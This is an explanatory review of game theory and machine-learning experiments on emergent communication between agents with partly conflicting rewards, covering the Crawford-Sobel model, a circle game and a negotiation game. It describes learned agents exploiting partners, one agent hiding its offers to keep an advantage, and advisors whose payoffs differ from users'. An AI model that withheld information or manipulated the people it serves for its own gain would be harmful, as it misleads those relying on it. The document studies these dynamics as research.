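# Emergent communication between agents with partly conflicting interests

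## What game theory predicts when sender and receiver want different things

Emergent communication is a field of machine learning that studies the codes neural networks develop when researchers give them a task and a communication channel. Most of the early work paired agents that were rewarded for the same outcome. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) paired agents that were rewarded for different outcomes and trained each one only on its own reward. The agents still shared useful information, but less of it as their goals diverged.

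Conflicting interests matter because AI agents increasingly act for different people. A sales assistant may work for the shop while it advises the customer, and a negotiating agent has to talk to the other side's agent. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases like these as the reason for studying advisors whose payoffs differ from the user's. Anyone who relies on such an agent's message has reason to ask whether it carries any information, whether it is literally true, and whether the exchange leaves both sides better off. These questions can have different answers, and the theory behind the 2021 paper covers information and benefit much more fully than truth.

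### The sender-receiver game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic set-up in 1969. One agent, the sender, knows something about the world but can only send a message. The other, the receiver, sees only the message and then takes an action that affects them both.

Lewis started from Paul Revere's lantern code, which *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) uses to explain the model. The sexton of a Boston church could see how the British army was coming, and Revere could prepare the defences. One lantern meant the army was coming by land, and two meant by sea. The sexton follows a rule for how many lanterns to hang given what he sees, and Revere follows a rule for what to prepare given how many lanterns he sees. The two rules form an equilibrium because neither man can do better by changing only his own.

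A single lantern has no natural connection to an army on land, so the reverse code would also be an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the sexton hangs the same lantern whatever he sees. Revere learns nothing from it and does best with an all-purpose defence. Since Revere ignores the signal, the sexton gains nothing by changing it. Game theorists call this babbling, meaning that the messages bear no relation to what the sender knows and the receiver therefore ignores them.

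*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a signaling game with two equally likely states. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. Each earns 0.5 on average if the receiver guesses and 1 if they use a working two-symbol code, so communication is worth 0.5 to each agent.

Lewis assumed rational agents who know a good deal about one another. Brian Skyrms showed in 1996 that natural selection can produce the same codes in organisms with little or no psychology. The argument also applies to other kinds of trial and error, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a network by making rewarded actions more likely. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes the standard experiments, in which the symbols start out with no meaning and no rules of use. The code the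 agents develop is called an emergent protocol.

### Why anyone would believe cheap talk

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly change the sender's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be useful when the speaker's and listener's interests partly conflict. A misinformed listener makes bad decisions, which hurt the speaker too if their interests overlap enough.

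Their running example is a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job below her ability and stressed in one above it, she tells the firm what she can do, and the firm has good reason to believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so the firm learns nothing from the claim.

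Farrell and Rabin also point out that the first version has equilibria with very strange codes. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low. She could even say that her ability is low when it is high and high when it is low, as long as the firm interprets her that way. Everything she said would be literally false, but the firm would still learn her ability and both sides would gain.

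The agents' interests are fully opposed in a constant-sum game, where one agent's gain always equals the other's loss. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that in the standard case, a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. Thomas Schelling had remarked on the contrast between shared and opposed interests in 1960. The cases between these extremes were harder to analyze.

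### The Crawford-Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict. In the textbook version of its model, known as the Crawford-Sobel model, the state x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees x and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal x, while the sender wants it to equal x + b, where b, the bias, is a positive number. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and the one it wanted. The model assumes, often unrealistically, that both sides know b, which helps the receiver because it knows the direction and size of the sender's bias.

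Suppose b = 0.12, the sender reports x exactly, and the receiver believes it. A sender that sees 0.40 wants the action 0.52, so it does better to report 0.52. The receiver could subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the sender gains by reporting 0.64. The sender can add back any fixed amount the receiver subtracts, so full revelation is not an equilibrium.

This argument applies only to precise messages. Suppose the receiver distinguishes two messages, "low" and "high", and responds to them with two actions that are far apart. The sender must then either tell the truth or induce the other action, because it can no longer distort its report slightly. For many states, the other action is so far beyond what the sender wants that telling the truth is better for it.

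Where do the borders between such intervals have to fall? Let one interval run from r to s and the next from s to t. A receiver that knows only the interval does best to choose its midpoint, so the two actions are (r + s)/2 and (s + t)/2. At the border itself the sender must be indifferent between them. If it weren't, senders just to one side of the border would switch messages. A sender at s wants the action s + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

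s + b = (r + 2s + t)/4

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b

So each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. With N intervals and a first interval of length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They have to add up to 1:

N × L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval needs a positive length, which is possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. The largest N that meets this condition is

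N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

For b = 0.12 the formula gives 1.60, which rounds up to two intervals. The first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1], and the receiver's actions are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from either action. A sender at 0.20 wants 0.32, so it truthfully reports "low", because the resulting action is only 0.19 too low, while reporting "high" would lead to an action 0.31 too high.

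The receiver's expected squared error in this equilibrium is about 0.035. Under babbling, it would choose 0.5 every time, and its expected squared error would be about 0.083. One bit from a biased sender therefore cuts the error by more than half.

The sender gains as well. Its expected loss is always the receiver's loss plus b², which comes to about 0.050 here, compared with 0.098 under babbling. Full revelation would be better for both, with a loss of zero for the receiver and only 0.014 for the sender. If the sender could commit to honesty before seeing the state, it would. Because it can't, and has an incentive to exaggerate once it knows x, both agents do worse than they would under full revelation.

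Smaller biases allow finer intervals. The losses and borders for the first four rows below come from Hasani Balyani and colleagues.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Borders between them | Receiver's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
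| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.04 the four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The messages are precise near 0 and vague near 1 because the sender is biased upward. A low report can be specific because it goes against the sender's interest, but a high report has to be vaguer because an exaggerating sender would also send it.

The cut-off at 0.25 can be checked by hand. Suppose the sender could reveal a state of exactly 0, while all other states were pooled and led to the action 0.5. With a bias of 0.25, a sender at 0 wants the action 0.25, which is equally far from 0 and 0.5. At any larger bias it strictly prefers 0.5, so even the sender with the lowest possible state no longer gains from revealing it, and informative communication breaks down. The cut-off does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in machine learning,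 a wider channel between agents with conflicting rewards cannot make fine-grained communication an equilibrium.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, sampled a large space of signalling games and measured how similarly sender and receiver ranked the possible actions in each state. The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, though a few games had one even when common interest, by these measures, was zero. The link between common interest and informative communication therefore looks robust, but the hard cut-off is specific to the model above, where the state is a single number and the sender's bias always runs in the same direction.

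Even a sender with a single goal can be informative when there is more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. If the seller reports which one is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too.

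### What the equilibria leave open

These results show which pairs of strategies would be stable if two agents were already using them, but not whether agents would find them. At b = 0.04 there are equilibria with four, three, two and one intervals. The one-interval equilibrium is babbling, which is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game.

Economists have reasons to expect the informative equilibria. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Wolitzky sets out a further argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which depends on whether a sender in the lowest state would like to prove it. Under babbling at b = 0.12, the sender would, because it wants the action 0.12 and gets 0.5, while proving the state would get it 0, which is closer. In the two-interval equilibrium it already gets 0.13, so it would not want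 to prove the state. Farrell and Rabin add that people with a common language don't treat each other's words as noise. They start from the usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

That last argument helps little with emergent protocols, whose symbols start with no usual meaning. If a network sends random symbols, its partner gains nothing by using them, and if the partner ignores the symbols, the sender gains nothing by organising them. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats a training run that ends with an unused channel as having converged correctly, but to the wrong equilibrium.

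Researchers disagree about whether learners can exchange more information than any equilibrium allows. Garrido-Merchán holds that an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium will not survive training, whatever the architecture. That is plausible when training converges, but it may not converge. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Wagner that agents whose strategies never converge can keep exchanging some information even in a zero-sum signalling game. They therefore chose to measure protocols that were still changing, and did not work out the equilibria of their own game. Theory gives a good guess about what learners will do, but only experiments can check it.

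### The belief that communication needs shared rewards

Until 2021, experiments seemed to contradict the theory. In the representative simulations that Lazaridou and Baroni surveyed, agents shared their reward, so their incentives were perfectly aligned. The few attempts with separate rewards had gone badly. Cao and colleagues reported in 2018 that self-interested agents failed to learn to communicate usefully in a negotiation game. Jaques and colleagues got such agents to communicate by rewarding them for influencing one another, but had only weak results without this extra reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the resulting impression that emergent communication is purely cooperative as a potential misconception.

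According to Noukhovitch and colleagues, both teams cited the Crawford-Sobel model to support their negative results. The model supports those results only where the conflict is severe. At moderate bias it predicts coarse but useful messages, so a failure to communicate there needs another explanation, such as a poor choice of game or agents stuck at babbling.

*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied competition between two teams, but the two agents within each team always received the same reward. In the terms of the Crawford-Sobel model, the bias between them was zero, so the paper is not a counterexample to the old belief. The teams played a question-and-answer game side by side. In each team, one agent saw an object and the other asked questions to work out some of its attributes. A team that failed while its rival succeeded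 received ten times the usual penalty, and in some versions the teams could overhear each other. Competition gave teammates a stronger reason to understand each other, and the agents became more accurate and their codes more informative.

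## The circle experiment: how much information passes as conflict grows

Testing that belief required a game in which the sender and receiver themselves have different goals, and the experimenter can set how different. Noukhovitch and colleagues made one by bending the Crawford-Sobel line into a circle. Each game starts with a random angle, which is the sender's target. The receiver's target is b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one token from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver sees only the token, not its own target, and picks an angle. Each agent's loss is the shortest distance around the circle, in degrees, between that angle and its own target.

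If b = 60 and the sender's target is 100, the receiver's target is 160. If the receiver picks 150, the sender loses 50 and the receiver loses 10. At b = 0 the two losses are always equal, so the agents have no conflict. At b = 180 the targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so every degree towards one is a degree away from the other. The losses always add up to 180, which makes the game constant-sum.

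If the receiver has no information about the targets, its guess will be 90 degrees from either target on average, whichever angle it picks, so the no-communication baseline is a loss of 90 for each agent. The agents can pass information only through the tokens and can't, for example, watch each other move. If either agent's average loss is below 90, the tokens must have conveyed information.

### How the networks learned

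Both agents were small networks with two hidden layers, about the smallest that could handle the task at b = 0. The receiver learned by backpropagation. Its loss changes smoothly with the angle it picks, so the training program can calculate which way to adjust each weight. This doesn't work directly for the sender, which chooses among separate tokens, so it learned by REINFORCE, a form of trial and error that draws a token at random from the network's current probabilities and makes that token more likely if the loss is low.

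Gumbel-Softmax is a common way to make the choice of token smooth enough for backpropagation. Noukhovitch and colleagues thought it inappropriate here because the sender's updates would then be computed through the receiver's network, giving the sender an unfair advantage when the two are competing. Their own method somewhat favors the receiver, which gets a precise training signal while the sender gets a noisy one.

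Each run lasted 7,500 updates of 64 games each, or 480,000 games. The researchers tested seven values of b, from 0 to 180 in steps of 30. For each value, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rates, layer sizes, vocabulary size (64, 128 or 256 tokens), and the strength of a bonus that keeps the sender trying different tokens. They averaged results over five random seeds and, because competing agents may never converge, over the last ten of 30 training epochs.

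### What the losses show

At moderate conflict, each agent beat the 90-degree baseline, which shows that emergent communication doesn't need a shared reward. At b = 120, the paper describes information transfer as "chaotic and negligible", and at b = 180, the tokens carried no information after some early instability.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that communication is proportional to cooperation. Their evidence is that the sum of the two losses rises with b in the best runs they found. But the sum would rise with b even if the sender revealed everything. The targets are b degrees apart, so the distances from any angle to the two targets add up to at least b. With a perfectly informed receiver, the sums across the seven conditions would be at least 0, 30, 60, 90 and so on, which on a graph would look like communication declining in a straight line.

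A fairer measure is how much of the possible improvement the agents achieved. Silence gives a sum of 180 and the best possible sum is b, so the share achieved is

(180 − sum) / (180 − b)

Suppose the sum is 90 at b = 60. The agents have gained 90 degrees out of a possible 120, or 75%. At b = 0, the same sum would mean they had gained only 50% of what was possible. So agents with conflicting goals can have the same summed loss as a fully cooperative pair while using their channel better. At b = 180 the formula divides by zero, because the sum is always 180 regardless of what the agents know.

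Even the corrected share doesn't measure information in bits. Any angle on the arc between the two targets gives the lowest possible sum of losses, and a larger b makes that arc longer and easier to hit. At b = 120, three tokens would be enough. Each would stand for a third of the circle, the receiver would answer with the far end of that third, and both agents would lose 60 degrees on average. The networks had at least 64 tokens and achieved next to nothing, so the failure at b = 120 is real and not an artifact of summing the losses. But the summed losses can't establish that the decline before that point was proportional.

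The result also fell short of perfect at b = 0, which the paper attributes to the limited vocabulary and unstable training. The vocabulary can't explain much of the shortfall, because 64 evenly spread tokens would leave each agent only about 1.4 degrees off on average.

The reported runs had the lowest summed loss out of 100 combinations of settings at each b. Picking the best runs is a reasonable way to show that such agents *can* learn to communicate, but it doesn't measure how often they do, and someone who trained a single pair with default settings might see much less communication. The paper also gives the range of its 100 test targets as 0 to 180 degrees, which is half the circle. That may be a slip for 360. If it isn't, the baseline of 90 is not exact on the test set, because a receiver that always answered 90 would be only 45 degrees from the sender's target on average.

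### A circle has no end to start from

A short calculation of the equilibria on a circle suggests that Noukhovitch and colleagues' result matches the Crawford-Sobel model less closely than they imply.

Suppose the receiver has one fixed answer for each token, and at least two of the answers differ. As on the line, the sender's choices divide the range of targets into intervals. Each border lies halfway between two neighbouring answers, and each answer is the midpoint of its interval plus b, since the receiver's target is b degrees further on. For two neighbouring intervals, from r to s and from s to t, the border condition is

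s = (r + 2s + t)/4 + b

which rearranges to

t − s = (s − r) − 4b

This is the interval rule from the line with the direction reversed, because here the receiver's target is the one further along. Each interval has to be 4b shorter than the one before it. This works on a line, where the sequence can start at one end and stop at the other. On a circle, the last interval borders the first, so the length would have to fall by 4b at every step and still return to its starting value after one full trip round, which is possible only if b = 0.

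So no informative equilibrium exists at any bias above zero if the vocabulary is finite and the receiver doesn't randomize. Both conditions hold in the experiment with tokens, where the receiver's network outputs a single angle for each token. By this reasoning, the agents should have ended up babbling at b = 30, as they did at b = 180, but their messages at b = 30 still carried information.

Letting the receiver randomize changes the answer. When b = 120, the circle can be cut into six slices of 60 degrees. The sender sends one message if its target is in the first, third or fifth slice, and another if it is in the second, fourth or sixth. A shift of 120 degrees moves each slice onto the next one in its group, so the message is equally informative about both targets. The receiver picks at random among the midpoints of the three slices in the group. Each agent then loses 85 degrees on average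 instead of 90, and neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. It conveys little information, but it exists at the same bias where the networks' communication broke down.

*Cheap Talk on the Circle* (Filipovich, 2007) studied this kind of game in general and found that a higher bias can go with more informative equilibria, the reverse of the usual relationship. The Crawford-Sobel theorem therefore does not predict the decline that the networks showed in this game. The decline resembles the pattern in the theorem but must have a different cause.

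Noukhovitch and colleagues report the likely cause in a footnote: their runs generally never converged to one policy, although both agents kept their losses low. To see how this could happen, suppose b = 30 and the sender uses some token for targets near 100. The receiver learns to answer 130, its own target. That answer is 30 degrees too far for the sender, so the sender does better by switching to a token that still leads to an answer near 100. The receiver then learns what the new token means and moves its answer for that one to 130 as well, so the code keeps rotating. But at any given moment the tokens still carry information about the target, so both agents can keep their losses below 90 for as long as they keep adjusting.

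This would also explain why a larger b hurts communication. The further apart the targets are, the further the code has to shift each time, and the harder it is for either network to adapt. The paper doesn't test this explanation. One test would be to freeze one agent partway through training and see how the other changes. If the frozen agent is the sender, and it has a precise code and always sends the same token for the same target, the receiver would learn the code, hit its own target every time, and leave the sender with a loss of b.

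### When the receiver gains and the sender loses

That outcome reveals a problem with the measures used so far. The summed loss would be exactly b, the best possible score, but at b = 120 the sender would lose 120 degrees, compared with 90 if it had stayed silent.

Noukhovitch and colleagues produced something close to this in a second version of the game, where the sender's message was a single number instead of a token. The number was drawn from a bell curve whose mean and variance the sender's network chose. The new protocols had a lower summed loss than the ones with tokens and were highly informative at every bias. But in the best runs at b = 120 and b = 150, the receiver landed close to its own target while the sender's loss was usually close to b, so the receiver was inferring its target from a message that only harmed the sender.

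The paper calls this manipulation, a term from biologists' work on animal signals. In ordinary speech the sender is the one who manipulates, but here either agent can manipulate the other. An exchange counts as communication only if it leaves both agents better off than no exchange. The table applies this condition at each level of conflict to two things a perfectly informed receiver might do. The figures follow from the rules of the game and are not experimental results.

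| Bias b | Gain over silence for each agent if the receiver picks the point halfway between the targets | Sender's gain over silence if the receiver picks its own target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 75 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 90 | 45 | 0 |
| 120 | 30 | −30 |
| 150 | 15 | −60 |

When b is below 90, the sender does better than it would without communicating, even if the receiver takes everything. The split is unfair, but it isn't manipulation by this definition. When b is above 90, the same behaviour by the receiver leaves the sender worse off than if it hadn't communicated.

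Earlier measures of communication can't detect this difference. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warned that a rise in reward is only a coarse sign of communication, and that messages can look informative without affecting any other agent. They proposed also measuring the causal influence of a message on the other agent's action. Jaques and colleagues based their influence reward on a similar quantity. Lazaridou and Baroni describe this kind of reward as the effect that silencing an agent's channel would have on the other agents' behaviour.

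At b = 120, two receivers may both know exactly where the targets are but act differently. One picks its own target, so it loses 0 and the sender loses 120. The other picks the halfway point, so each agent loses 60. The joint loss is 120 in both cases, and causal influence can't distinguish them either, because the message completely determines the action each time. Causal influence measures how much a message affects the action, so it is high even when the receiver uses the message to exploit the sender. Researchers who use such a measure to choose their settings, or as a reward, may end up selecting for exploitation.

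As a partial remedy, Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the sum of the squared losses. At b = 60, splits of 0/60 and 30/30 both add up to 60, but their squares add up to 3,600 and 1,800, so the even split scores better. For a given pair of targets, the sum of squares is lowest when the receiver picks the point halfway between them.

The researchers call this a heuristic and say that one still has to check that both agents gain. The check is needed because the squared measure can rank exploitation ahead of silence. At b = 120, silence scores 90² + 90² = 16,200, while full exploitation of the sender scores 0² + 120² = 14,400. A fair split ranks well ahead of both.

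Across all 100 combinations of settings, not only the best, senders and receivers that used tokens had fairly similar losses. The receiver usually did somewhat better, and a few runs at b = 120 and 150 were manipulative. When the messages were numbers, the sender's loss was usually about b higher than the receiver's at every level of conflict. Very few of those runs at b = 120 and 150 left the sender better off than silence.

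A sender trained only on its own loss should learn to avoid this, since it can hold its average loss to 90 by sending the same message every time, whatever the receiver does. The receiver has the same guarantee, because it can ignore the messages and always pick the same angle. Manipulation, in the paper's sense, therefore cannot be an equilibrium of this game. Wherever it persists, the losing agent has failed to learn a strategy that would lower its loss.

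The paper's appendix supports this reading. The researchers had the sender's network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, and changed nothing else. Manipulation became much rarer, and the best run at b = 120 now split the losses fairly evenly. The agents also performed much better overall at both b = 120 and b = 150. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE is bad at learning a variance directly, and that this may have caused the sender's poor results.

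So b = 120 isn't a fixed limit on communication between agents that learn. At that level of conflict, communication with tokens broke down and the first version with numbers became exploitative, but a small change to the sender's network gave a fairly even result.

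## The negotiation experiment and why one agent stays silent

In the circle game, both agents have the same 90-degree loss without communication, so both can gain from a working code. In a negotiation, one agent may already get everything it wants without communicating, and so have nothing to gain. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that this explains why self-interested agents failed to communicate in the 2018 negotiation game.

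### The rules and the stakes

The game comes from *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). Two agents, A and B, divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own values for the items, from 0 to 10 per unit, and can't see the other's. They take turns proposing a split, starting with A. Either agent can end the game by accepting the other's last proposal, and each then earns the value of the items it gets. If they run out of turns, or if one accepts a proposal for more items than the pool contains, both earn nothing.

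For example, a pool might contain two peppers, three cherries and one strawberry. A values each pepper at 1, each cherry at 2 and the strawberry at 8, while B values them at 4, 2 and 1, respectively.

| What B gets | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| The peppers | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| The peppers and the cherries | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Everything | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The agents' combined score depends on how they split the items, so the game is not constant-sum. Both agents value the cherries equally, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, but if A gives B the peppers, A loses only 2 points and B gains 8. If A can take everything, it still has no reason to give up the peppers, because 16 points is the most it can earn. Both would score higher if B could give A 3 points in exchange for the peppers, but the rules don't allow agents to transfer points.

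### What the agents did with each channel

Cao and colleagues trained self-interested agents in four versions of a negotiation, which differed in what each agent could see from the other. In every version the agents made proposals, and these determined the split. In the silent version, an agent saw nothing from the other, so it had to accept or refuse each offer blind. In the second, it saw the other's proposals. In the third, it saw only a string of tokens with no assigned meaning and no necessary link to the hidden proposal. In the fourth, it saw both the proposals and the tokens.

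The joint rewards below come from Cao and colleagues. They are averages over 20 random seeds, given as a share of the most the two agents could have earned together. The descriptions of the splits are based on Noukhovitch and colleagues, who repeated the experiment for their 2021 paper.

| What the other agent sees | Joint reward in Cao and colleagues | Split in Cao and colleagues | Split in the 2021 reproduction |
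|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | B takes nearly everything | A takes nearly everything |
| Proposals | 0.87 | Even | Nearly even, A slightly ahead |
| Free tokens | 0.75 | Fairly even on average, but unstable | Same as with no channel |
| Both | 0.87 | Even | Nearly even, A slightly ahead |

An agent values an item at 5 on average, and the higher of the two agents' values averages about 6.8. If one agent always takes the whole pool, the pair therefore earns roughly three quarters of the maximum joint reward. The joint rewards for silence and for free tokens are both close to that level.

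The even split with free tokens was also less fair than it sounds, because it was even only on average across games. Cao and colleagues report that the agents "randomly alternate taking all the items" and that their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol.

The agents bargained when they could see each other's proposals. In one game that Cao and colleagues report, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Each item was worth 8, 7 and 1 points respectively to agent A, and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. In its second proposal, A asked for three peppers and four cherries, which would have left B with 21 points. B countered by asking for four peppers and one cherry, which gave B 35 points and A 37, for a total of 72 out of a possible 77. B could hold out for more because it saw what A was offering, which it can't do in the silent version.

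Cao and colleagues thought the token channel failed because the agents' interests diverged too far, as in the Crawford-Sobel model. They also thought it failed partly because the agents played each game only once, and suggested that with repeated play, an agent could punish a partner whose messages didn't match its proposals. Lazaridou and Baroni also read the result as support for the game theory.

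The same paper gives evidence that missing information was only a small part of the problem. Cao and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on the sum of both rewards. With free tokens, these pairs reached 0.99 of the best joint reward, so networks of this kind can learn to use the channel. But they reached 0.95 without any communication. An agent can keep the items it values at 6 or more and give away the rest without knowing the other agent's values. By the same kind of calculation as above, that rule earns about 93% of the best total. Self-interested agents fell short mainly because nothing rewarded them for giving anything away. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested a version of the game with public values, and agents trained with a standard algorithm on their own rewards still failed to reach the better split.

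### The result that did not reproduce

Noukhovitch and colleagues came close to the original results when proposals were visible and when both channels were open. When the agents couldn't communicate, one again took nearly everything, but this time it was A instead of B. They think A is the more natural winner because it moves first, as in the ultimatum game, where one player makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Cao and colleagues had tried to remove this advantage by drawing the number of turns at random, between 4 and 10, but that didn't help in the reproduction.

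The change of winner could come from small differences in training, because both outcomes are equilibria. If A always demands everything and never accepts an offer, B earns nothing whatever it does, so it gains nothing by holding out. The same is true with the roles reversed. In the original experiment, silent games lasted 3.00 turns on average, which is consistent with B making its demand on the second turn and A giving in on the third.

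The results with free tokens are harder to reconcile. Adding tokens turned one-sided domination into an unstable back-and-forth in the original experiment but changed essentially nothing in the reproduction. The original code was not public, so Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original team, including Lazaridou, who co-wrote both papers. After their own code was working, they spent several weeks on the discrepancy and could not explain it.

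They consider their own result more plausible because a dominant agent has no reason to let a token channel lead to a fair split. This argument is weaker than it seems, since Cao and colleagues describe two agents taking turns at winning everything, with a joint reward no higher than without communication. Neither experiment found that free tokens helped self-interested agents negotiate. The results differ on whether an apparently unused channel can change the balance between the agents, and nobody has established why it would.

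Training settings are one possible cause. ASAPP Research's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), a partial reimplementation, reports a reward of about 0.25 for self-interested agents with both channels. After its developers reduced the bonuses for trying different actions, the reward rose to at least 0.80. This shows that results in this game can depend heavily on training settings, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the developers report no result for self-interested agents with free tokens alone.

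### Agent A hides its offers

Tokens may have changed nothing in the reproduction because the agents were unable to develop a code, or because one of them was better off without one. To distinguish between these explanations, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the free tokens with something much easier to learn. For each of the three items, an agent chose only whether to reveal or mask that part of its proposal. It could reveal everything by making the same three yes-or-no choices in every game, and the revealed numbers already had a meaning.

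The rewards did not change. B revealed much of what it proposed, while A masked everything.

Difficulty in learning doesn't explain this pattern well. An agent that had learned nothing would mask items roughly at random, but A had settled on masking all of them. Masking also benefited A, which took nearly the whole pool when its proposals were hidden and only slightly more than half when they were visible. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that A had learned to suppress communication, and that agents can't be expected to learn to communicate unless both can gain from it.

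B's messages were informative, and they were truthful because the masked channel made false messages impossible, but B gained nothing from them. A could read B's proposals and keep demanding everything.

B might have done better by treating a hidden offer as a bad one and refusing it, but this would have helped only if A responded by revealing its offers or making better ones. In any single game, B earned almost nothing whether it refused or gave in, so training did little to encourage refusal. Cao and colleagues suggest that repeated play would help, which seems more convincing here than as an explanation of why the agents developed no code.

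Still, the masking experiment skips the hardest part of emergent communication, getting two networks to agree on what a symbol means. It shows that A's incentives are enough to keep it silent even when communicating is easy, but not that the agents with free tokens would have developed a code if A had had an incentive to communicate. ASAPP Research's agents had some trouble developing one even when they shared a reward, scoring about 0.83 with free tokens and at least 0.90 in silence.

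The condition also has exceptions, because some senders in the circle game kept communicating even though they lost by it. An agent that loses by communicating will stop only if it can learn how to, and A only had to learn to mask three numbers.

### A new way to end the game

If A stays silent because silence benefits it, making silence worse for A should get it to communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues did this by changing how a game ends. Agents could no longer simply accept a proposal. Instead, the game ended when an agent matched the other agent's last proposal.

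Under the old rule, B could accept a split with a yes-or-no choice, even with no information about the split, and it learned to accept more often than was in its interest. Under the new rule, B has to name the exact split that A proposed. A pool of two peppers, three cherries and one strawberry allows 24 splits, and a pool with five of each allows 216, so a blind guess rarely succeeds. B could learn to always propose that A get everything, but that earns B nothing, so training doesn't encourage it.

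Both agents now did equally badly in silence, but both earned clearly more with free tokens, so the exchange wasn't manipulation in the paper's sense. The agents still had separate rewards and played each game only once, so useful communication in a game like this requires neither a shared reward nor repeated play. The success also makes it less likely that free tokens had failed earlier only because the networks couldn't develop a code.

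It was a modest success, since the rewards fluctuated during training and the total stayed low. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the low total to how competitive the game is, since agents with similar values have little to gain from trading. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents drew their values in the same way when they could see each other's proposals, and in that case the rewards looked much as they had under the old rule. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the difficulty of building a code while both agents keep changing.

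Besides removing A's advantage, the new rule requires an agent to match the other's offer, and both earn nothing if it can't. Under the old rule, an agent could close a deal without knowing anything about that offer. The agents now have a problem much like that of Revere and the sexton, where both sides want the signal understood. The tokens may have helped them mainly to name the same split, rather than to learn what the other agent valued, and higher rewards alone don't show which happened.

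The result supports the condition that both agents must be able to gain, but the rule change made silence worse for A and also gave both agents something new to communicate about, so either effect could explain the result. A cleaner test would keep the new ending and give A a fixed reward whenever the agents fail to agree. If that reward were close to what A could expect from a deal, only B would gain much from communicating through the tokens, and A's messages should again carry no information.

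## Later evidence from learning algorithms and language models

The networks in the two 2021 experiments often failed to converge, which made their behaviour hard to compare with theory. Later studies returned to the Crawford-Sobel line, where the equilibria are known, and used learning algorithms simple enough to analyse mathematically. Other researchers have tested language models, whose words already have meanings when the game begins.

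### A code that keeps changing

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that uses Q-learning. The sender keeps a table of how well each message has done in each state and usually sends the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random. The states are evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, and there are as many messages as states. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy, but not which messages are random trials, and always responds with the average state for the message it gets. The model is meant to fit a platform like Airbnb, which sends price suggestions to so many hosts that no single host can influence the algorithm.

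Babbling is unstable when the sender and receiver want the same thing. Suppose every message is meaningless and the receiver always answers 0.5. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in state 0.9, the receiver's answer to it rises a little above 0.5. This makes the message better for state 0.9 and worse for state 0.1, so the sender uses it more in high states and less in low ones, which pushes the answer up further.

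Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 states, any stable outcome achieves at least 98% of what the two sides could gain by communicating. Their simulated runs ended with between 98.0% and 99.7% of that gain, and none reached full revelation, even when they started there. The random trials prevent full revelation. Because any message might be a trial, the receiver shifts its answers towards 0.5. The sender learns to compensate by exaggerating in the extreme states, which then end up sharing messages.

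This escape from babbling requires a receiver that notices the slightest change in the sender's habits. When both networks are untrained, the receiver lacks this sensitivity, so the proof doesn't show that they would escape too.

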